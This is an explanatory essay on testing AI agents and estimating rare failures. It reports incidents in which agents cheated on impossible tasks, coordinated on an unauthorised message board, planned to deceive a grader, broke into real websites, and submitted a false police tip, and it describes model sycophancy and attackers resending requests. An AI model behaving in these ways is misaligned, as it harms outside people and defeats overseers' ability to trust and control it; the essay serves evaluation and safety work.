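Testers sometimes leave out the safeguards on purpose. This is standard in tests of hacking skill, where a filter that blocked the model's attempts would hide what the model could do. Running the same test with and without the safeguards measures both the deployed product and the underlying model, and the difference between the results shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

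### One agent in the test, many in use

Companies increasingly run many agents together, but a test with a single agent can't show how agents influence one another. For example, if one agent cheats and gets the result accepted, others that can see its work may cheat the same way.

A group also contains more agents that might start the cheating. Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in 1,000 runs. A test with 100 separate runs has about a 90% chance of finding no cheating. But a group of 256 such agents has about a 23% chance of containing at least one that cheats without seeing another agent do it first. If the others copy it, the rate of cheating in the deployed product could be hundreds of times the rate for a single agent.

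Agents that share a task could also become careless, as people in groups do. Each person sometimes does less because others might do the work, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Adding a second checker can make things worse if each checker relies on the other. An agent that catches a dangerous combination of medicines 90% of the time misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two agents that each still catch 90% will both miss it only 1% of the time, but two that rely on each other and each catch only 60% will both miss it 16% of the time. At the pharmacy, the agent that talks to the customer might leave the question about other medicines to the agent that checks the order, which might approve the order as if someone had already asked.

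Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism among the agents did not reliably help. Both of the measures that helped are easy to try in a test. The pharmacy could give the same 200 orders to one agent, to a team, and to a team with a safety lead, and compare how many dangerous combinations get through.

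Testers could check for copying by adding a scripted agent that marks calls to customers as made when nobody has made them. They would first let the system accept the false entries and see whether other agents began making them too. A second run, in which the system rejects the false entries, would show whether rejection is enough to stop the copying.

Testers may even get a group when they meant to test individuals. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

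### When the test reaches the outside world

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some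 risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

A mistake in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. They soon found a way to produce the required answers. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify any answer obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

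Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. They came to use it mainly to share information and ideas, mostly about ways to cheat. Methods of cheating can therefore spread quickly through a group. The incident is weaker evidence that honest agents learn to cheat from others, because many of these agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

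METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This was large-scale metagaming, and it made the agents behave worse.

The conclusion about the agents' motives rests mostly on what they wrote in their reasoning and messages. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the activity. The large number of agents involved is probably more certain than their motives.

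Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies' models seemed focused on completing their evaluations rather than on independent goals. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' intentions, but less so about the danger, because customers will also give agents impossible tasks, and an agent that breaks into a company's systems to finish a task does as much damage as one pursuing its own goals.

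According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions in its incidents described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Several models then attacked real systems. One, an internal research model, compromised a company's application. Axios reported that during its run, this model identified an account it had reached as unrelated to the exercise and stopped the attack.

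That is only one case, but it suggests that a model's belief about whether a situation is real can affect how much harm it will do. A model can look safer than it is if it recognises a test, and it can attack somebody's business if it wrongly believes that it is in a simulation.

Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for other cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All the cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so one faulty setting had affected tests of several models.

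Internet access can be dangerous in a test even when the testers intend it. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

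Tests that don't involve hacking can still cause trouble. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model submitted a tip stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

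Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, sign in or register on any site, give out personal details, or send anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Like any list of anticipated risks, the instructions could not cover risks nobody had thought of. Software that blocked every submission except to approved pages would have stopped the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms.

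After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects the public but makes the tests less like real use, since customers use Claude on the live web. Testers who watch an agent work on a saved copy of a website may learn little about what it does when a page changes, a payment fails or a stranger replies.

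The harm from realistic testing grows with the number of runs. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 50,000 tasks on live websites will produce about five harmful acts. The people affected have not agreed to take part, and unlike customers they get nothing in return. A large test on the live web can harm them much as a release would, and it may have fewer safeguards.

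Testers can keep much of the realism by giving the agent copies of whatever it could damage. Simulated tools, like those OpenAI used to replay coding tasks, suit most runs. The next step might be a working copy of the product with invented customers, and then read-only access to live information. Letting an agent act on real systems would be justified only for questions that testers can't answer in these settings, and then only in a few runs with a person approving each action.

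Before starting the agents, someone should check that the test setting is sealed by trying from inside it to reach an outside website, another agent's run and the grader. Every attempt should fail, and an alarm should sound if an agent succeeds later. Reading the transcripts afterwards was far too slow to prevent harm at the scale of the Hugging Face incident. A person or another program should also confirm that each task has a solution, and the agents should have an acceptable way to report any task that doesn't.

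For the pharmacy, this means a copy of the order system, invented prescriptions, and a booking tool that sends calls to a queue only the testers can see. The assistant would use the same instructions and filters as in the app, and its messages would contain no sign of a test. The copy can't show whether a pharmacist would understand a booking and ring the customer in time. The pharmacy can test that with a few dozen bookings on the real system, with staff posing as customers and a pharmacist who knows the calls are part of a test.

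## Estimating how often a failure will happen, including rare ones

The pharmacy's staff can't read all 100,000 test answers, so an automated grader has to count the failures. When a failure is rare, even a grader that makes few mistakes can get the count badly wrong.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4's traffic. Suppose a grader looking for a failure this common catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of good turns. In 100,000 turns, it would flag about 32 of the 35 failures and about 100 of the 99,965 good turns, so only 24% of its flags would be right. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate.

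A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as graders in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They describe a rate of 3%, achieved on one task by a grader they had trained, as "very low". At that rate, the grader in the example would wrongly flag about 3,000 turns, and about 1% of its flags would be right. On a test set like theirs, where half the examples are failures, 97% of its flags would be right. A tester therefore can't use a grader's results on a balanced test to judge how far to trust its flags when failures are rare.

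Graders that missed fewer failures tended to raise more false alarms. Asking them to quote evidence helped them catch more safety violations but also made them flag many more harmless answers. Skill at spotting one kind of failure also did not carry over to others. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task.

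### Correcting the count by hand

A tester who knows how often the grader errs can work back to the true rate. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures the grader catches, and $f$ the share of good turns it wrongly flags. The share of all turns that it flags is then

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. In the example, $p$ is 0.1315%, so the corrected rate is 0.0315% ÷ 0.899, or 35 per 100,000.

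The error rates have to come from answers that people have labelled, and estimating how often a rare failure happens requires a very precise value of $f$. If people label 1,000 good turns, they should expect one false alarm, but there is a 37% chance that they see none. If they see none, the formula gives 146 failures per 100,000, and if they see two, it gives a negative rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval to publish with the corrected figure, which would at least show how uncertain that figure is.

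Checking the flags usually takes less work, and the tester then doesn't need to know $f$. There are only about 131 flags, and if people confirm 32, the grader has caught 32 real failures per 100,000 turns. Dividing 32 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of about 36 failures per 100,000 turns.

That catch rate is now the weakest part of the estimate. Testers can estimate it by giving the grader failures they already know about, but those may be easier to catch than the rest. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on agents that carried out transactions for customers. The check caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. When such a check flags nothing, testers can't put an upper limit on the true rate unless people also label some conversations. If the check flags one turn in ten, the true share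 of defective turns might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because the study measured the catch rate for kinds of defect, not for single turns.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a grader's error rates measured on one model can be reused when testing the next only if the grader errs equally often on both models' answers. That is doubtful if the new model fails in new ways or hides its failures better.

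The same paper describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found and uses the grader only to adjust it. Suppose people find failures in 1.5% of 2,000 answers, and the grader flags 2.0% of those answers but 2.6% of the full set. The full set seems slightly worse than the sample, so the tester adds the 0.6-point difference and gets 2.1%. If the grader's flags don't match real failures well, the method adds only part of the difference. This works well for fairly common failures, but if a failure occurs in 35 of 100,000 turns, 2,000 hand-checked answers have about an even chance of containing no example.

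### What a clean sample rules out

To look for failures that the grader missed, people at the pharmacy could read 1,000 of the turns it didn't flag. Suppose they find nothing wrong. If the true rate among these turns is $p$, the chance of a clean sample of $n$ turns is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

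For 1,000 turns the limit is 0.3%. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but the sample can't show that. A rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million turns. In the pharmacy's case, the grader could have missed up to 300 failures per 100,000 turns, over nine times as many as it caught.

The rule also assumes that the turns are representative and independent, and that the reader would notice a failure. If the 1,000 turns come from only 50 customers, and a failure tends to run through a whole conversation, the sample may be little more informative than 50 independent observations, which would raise the upper limit to about 6%. If the reader is a grader that catches only a fifth of failures, finding none in 1,000 turns still leaves an upper limit of 1.5%.

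Very rare failures usually won't appear in any sample a company can afford. A failure that occurs once in 10 million turns has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of a million turns. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same failure would happen about 250 times a day.

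Measuring a failure rate takes even more data than finding one example, because the precision depends on the number of failures counted. Ten failures give a margin of error of roughly 60% either way, and 100 failures give about 20%. To collect 100 examples of a one-in-10-million failure, a company would have to check about a billion turns. Replaying old conversations doesn't avoid this requirement, because a replay is also a sample.

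### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random variation, it complied at least once with 74%.

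Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They define the *elicitation probability* of a request as the chance that a single answer to it shows the failure. Two requests can both get safe answers in the test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in 100 and one in a billion.

They then define three measures of risk for a release in which users send $n$ requests. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among those requests. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each request once:

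$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The total risk can be high even if no single request is particularly dangerous. If customers send the pharmacy 100,000 requests, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of a bad answer, there is an 86% chance of at least one bad answer.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

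which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer requests reach the higher scores. By definition, one request in $n$ scores above the threshold $Q_\psi(n)$, so $S$ equals $1/n$ there and

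$$-\ln n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The paper prints this result with $\ln n - b$. This appears to be a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the line before. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{-Q_\psi(n)} = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, less than one. Jones and colleagues call this the *Gumbel-tail method*, after a standard distribution for extreme values.

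Suppose a company finds that the riskiest 1% of its test requests have elicitation probabilities above 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 0.01. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third each time the share of requests shrinks tenfold.

| Share of requests above the threshold | $-\ln p$ | Threshold probability |
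|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The company should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to have about a 13% chance of producing the failure each time somebody sends it. The formula with the wrong sign would have given 99%.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test, so a few requests can change the forecast a lot. The final figure would have been 0.04 if the second measured threshold had been 0.005 instead of 0.01, and 0.29 if the threshold had been 0.02.

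### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 questions that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each question. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

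The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these probabilities were tiny, however, so even a very large ratio could be a small absolute difference.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, which software can calculate directly. But a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences, so they also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each request at least 100 times and a program looked for a revealing keyword. These forecasts, for up to 10,000 requests, were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the researchers assumed that no request would ever be worse than the worst one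 in the test. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation was much shorter than going from 1,000 requests to a billion, which is a factor of a million. The researchers never forecast more than about a thousand times beyond the size of the test in any of their experiments.

The test requests also have to vary as much as real ones do, because testing only one wording of a request can miss a high risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ordinary language, without trying to get round any safeguard. For one hateful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

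### Checking risky cases more often

Only one in 500 of the pharmacy's conversations is about combining medicines, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. A tester who can check only 1,000 conversations by hand can include more of these by using *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the conversations into groups, sampling each group separately, and weighting the results by each group's share of real use.

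Suppose the pharmacy checks 500 conversations about combining medicines and 500 others. It finds dangerous advice in 30 of the first group and none of the second. The raw failure rate is 3%, but the weighted rate is

$$0.002 \times \frac{30}{500} + 0.998 \times \frac{0}{500} = 0.00012$$

or 12 per 100,000. The zero needs care. By the rule of three, the second group could have a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which would add about 600 failures per 100,000 and make the 12 almost irrelevant. The pharmacy can lower this limit by checking more of the other conversations. It could also have a grader rank them by how suspicious they look, then treat the most suspicious as a group of their own.

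*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the choice of risky cases. Its method repeatedly shifts the sampling toward the kinds of questions a model gets wrong, then weights the results to correct for the shift. For models with error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, the estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the rate itself. Plain random sampling would need about 100 million questions to reach that precision at an error rate of 0.01%.

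Testers can also oversample risky answers to a single request. In *importance sampling*, they generate answers with a second model that fails more often, and give each answer a weight that undoes the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the real model would give answer $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the same probability for the altered model, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 answers, and the real model is on average 2,000 times less likely to give those failing answers. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one failure in 10,000 answers. If the tester had taken 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failures.

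Angell and colleagues made their altered models by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from brute force but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so the pharmacy couldn't use it on a model it rents through an API. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models that don't reason before replying.

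Grader mistakes can be especially damaging here. An ordinary good answer may have a weight of about 1, because both models are similarly likely to give it. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer among 500, the mistake adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 20 times the true rate in the example.

### Failures that the altered model seldom produces

Importance sampling can go wrong even with a perfect grader. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the estimate becomes unstable unless the altered model covers all the likely ways of failing.

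The pharmacy's assistant might fail in two ways when a customer asks about warfarin and ibuprofen. It may say that the two are safe together, or it may add both to the order without comment. In this example, the real model makes each mistake once in 20,000 answers, so it fails once in 10,000. The altered model makes the first mistake in a fifth of its answers and the second only once in 100,000. A tester who samples 500 answers from the altered model will nearly always see only the first mistake and estimate half the true failure rate. In about one in 200 such tests, the second mistake will appear with a weight of 5 and push the estimate to over 1%, a hundred times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a company normally runs the test once.

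Yang and colleagues built their altered models by changing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. To keep the estimates stable, they limited how far the altered model could drift from the original. On two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2, they estimated the chances of over 300 rare events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, such as particular words appearing in an answer, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. In one set of tests on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one. However, these were simple events that a program could check.

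*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods reproduce the full range of a model's rare behaviours. The researchers generated a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for simple features such as a swear word or a Chinese character. No method was both efficient and faithful. Writing special instructions for the model was efficient, but the resulting examples remained quite unlike the real ones, however much computing the researchers used. Training the model on real examples worked better, but required finding those examples first, which is the work such methods are supposed to avoid. Because the methods struggle even with simple features, estimates of how often an agent will fail in complicated ways deserve a good deal of suspicion.

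### Keeping the original model

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, generates answers with the original model rather than an altered one. It starts many answers and pauses them at intervals to make extra copies of those that look likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight, which the method adjusts whenever it copies or drops an answer so that the final estimate is right on average.

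On a small story-writing model, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling at estimating a one-in-80,000 event. The average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference figure, but single runs varied by more than the figure itself, so a company that ran the method only once could get a badly wrong estimate.

Weighted Ensemble's other advantage is that its estimates stay fairly accurate when the definition of a failure changes. This may matter more to testers, who often change that definition. Liu and colleagues widened the definition after generating the answers, to cover over six times as many cases. Estimates that reused answers from altered models were then about 60% too low, because those models' answers were concentrated on the original failure. Weighted Ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

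Another approach divides a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer of over 1,000 words, 10% of those produce over 5,000, and 10% of those produce over 20,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer of over 20,000 words. RareTrap, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, works this way and needs only a model's answers. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. But the method needs a severity score that rises by degrees, such as the length of an answer, so it is poorly suited to all-or-nothing failures, such as an agent deleting a customer database. RareTrap also builds its prompts from randomly chosen pieces of text, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading its results as rates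 in real use.

When estimates disagree, the better choice depends on whether overestimating or underestimating would do more harm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned exactly zero, and another tended to overestimate. Their own method usually did best when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated could do better. If a pharmacy's assistant could fail in a way that kills a customer, the pharmacy should probably prefer an estimate that is too high. For a failure that only annoys people, false alarms would waste its engineers' time.

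### When users adapt or conditions change

All these estimates assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they point out that attackers may adjust their requests to the model.

The simplest way for attackers to adjust is to send the same request again. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a short program can send it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Attackers also share requests that work. In the earlier example, the worst of 100,000 requests had a 13% chance of causing the failure, which adds little to the total if the request is sent once. If someone posts it on a forum and 10,000 people each send it once, the company would expect about 1,300 failures.

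Conditions can change even without an attacker. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and fails in one of every 10,000 over the year. There could be ten failures every day, or all 3,650 could happen on the one day when a faulty update reached the stock list. In the second case, a sample from the week before would contain no failures, and the rule of three would give a low limit on the failure rate that no longer applied after the update.

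Agents that copy one another can all fail at once, so multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents does not estimate the chance that many will fail in the same hour.

### Catastrophic risks

The acceptable rate of a catastrophic failure may be far too low to measure. Suppose society would tolerate at most one such failure in a trillion turns, which is a little over a year of ChatGPT's reported traffic. By the rule of three, a company would need three trillion turns without a failure to show that its model met this standard. At 2.5 billion turns a day, that would take over three years, and the company would have replaced the model long before then. Testing on live users would also expose them to the failure.

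Forecasting from the riskiest requests requires less data, but it assumes that the pattern in those requests continues far beyond anything the tester has observed. A model that behaves well in every ordinary situation might still behave dangerously in one that has never arisen, such as its first unsupervised access to a power grid. Ordinary conversations contain no weaker version of that situation for the method to extrapolate from.

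Testers can learn more by breaking the path to a catastrophe into steps and measuring each one. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive act in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a safeguard fails to stop one attempt in 1,000. If the safeguard works equally well on every attempt, one task in 100 million ends in catastrophe. But attempts in real use may be cleverer than the examples the safeguard's makers tested, or unlike them. If the safeguard misses half of these attempts, the rate is one in 200,000, which is 500 times higher.

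## Deciding on release and correcting the tests afterwards

A company can measure many risks carefully and still make a bad decision about a release. In April 2025, most of OpenAI's test results for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, were good. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

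### What each check showed

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's checks on a new model. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. However, some of the expert testers, who chat freely with each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off.

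No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had anticipated this risk, since its published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour, whereas it had overlooked medical spam in GPT-3's early days. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). But nobody had turned the risk into a score that could stop a release.

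Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and that staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts may describe the same complaints, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. In either case, managers knew some testers had doubts and chose to rely on users' positive reactions.

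The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained in public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The March version that OpenAI had just restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

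### How harmless changes can add up

The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer for quality and for users' approval, and gives approval a weight of $w$. A frank answer beats a flattering one by 2 points on quality but loses by 3 points on approval. Training then favours the frank answer only if

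$$2(1-w) > 3w$$

which means that $w$ must be below 0.4. If the weight starts at 0.2 and one change raises it to 0.32, frankness still wins. A second change of the same size is also harmless by itself. Together they raise the weight to 0.44, and training begins to reward flattery.

These numbers are invented, and the real causes are less certain than the example suggests. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Testing each change separately could not have ruled out an interaction, since three changes can occur in seven combinations. OpenAI tested the combined model but did not measure its sycophancy.

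### Why users' approval was a poor signal

Experiments with volunteers suggest why the A/B test went wrong. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes one by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. In another experiment, by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more, according to Lee (2026) in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*.

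But people don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away, some with a chatbot's help. Participants rated a chatbot made more sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already sycophantic, so it may have been close to the level people like best. Investment choices are also less personal than a quarrel with a partner. A product team therefore can't assume that high approval indicates either flattery or good advice.

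How often users return is no better a measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users of the April update were more likely to come back daily. But in earlier research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may just use it more, but it is still hard to treat a rise in daily use as a good sign without knowing why it happened.

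### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between personalities.

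OpenAI introduced the sycophancy test with GPT-5 in August 2025. When users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. A similarly small change in tone had gone wrong in April, but this time the company had a measurement. By that autumn, users could also choose between personalities. In October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, with new test sets for sensitive conversations. It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

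OpenAI has been less consistent about publishing what it finds. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, reports results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. The company still pays attention to the problem. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, a research lead said that a May 2026 update had improved on sycophancy, but the article gives no score. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for the same update describes the new writing style and the removal of a feature, but doesn't mention sycophancy or any known behavioural limitation.

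The August 2026 update also tested OpenAI's promise about blocking releases. In difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of responses on self-harm that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no rise in bad responses in online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two sets of results disagreed. It had already promised to investigate the same kind of disagreement with GPT-5.5 Instant.

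There are good arguments for that decision. The online experiments tracked bad responses, which are a better measure than approval, and the simulated users were deliberately hard to handle. The new model also did better than every version before June. But online experiments can easily miss a rise in something rare. If 100,000 people tried the new version for a week and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 150 people. Suppose the new version answered 6% of them badly, and the old version answered 2% badly in a group of the same size. The counts would be about nine and three, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.15). OpenAI does not report the size of its experiment, so it's hard to judge how reassuring the result was.

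Independent tests from 2026 suggest that sycophancy is still common. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend in this measure after 2024. These results are compatible with the large fall in sycophancy that OpenAI measured for GPT-5, because OpenAI used a different test and compared only its own models.

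Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models Reddit posts about personal conflicts. For half of the posts, other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the researchers counted answers that validated the writer, softened criticism or accepted the writer's account of events. For the other half, users had sided with the writer. The researchers also gave the models the opposing side's version of each of these conflicts, and counted cases in which a model told both sides that they had done nothing wrong.

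| Assistant | Through the developer interface | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
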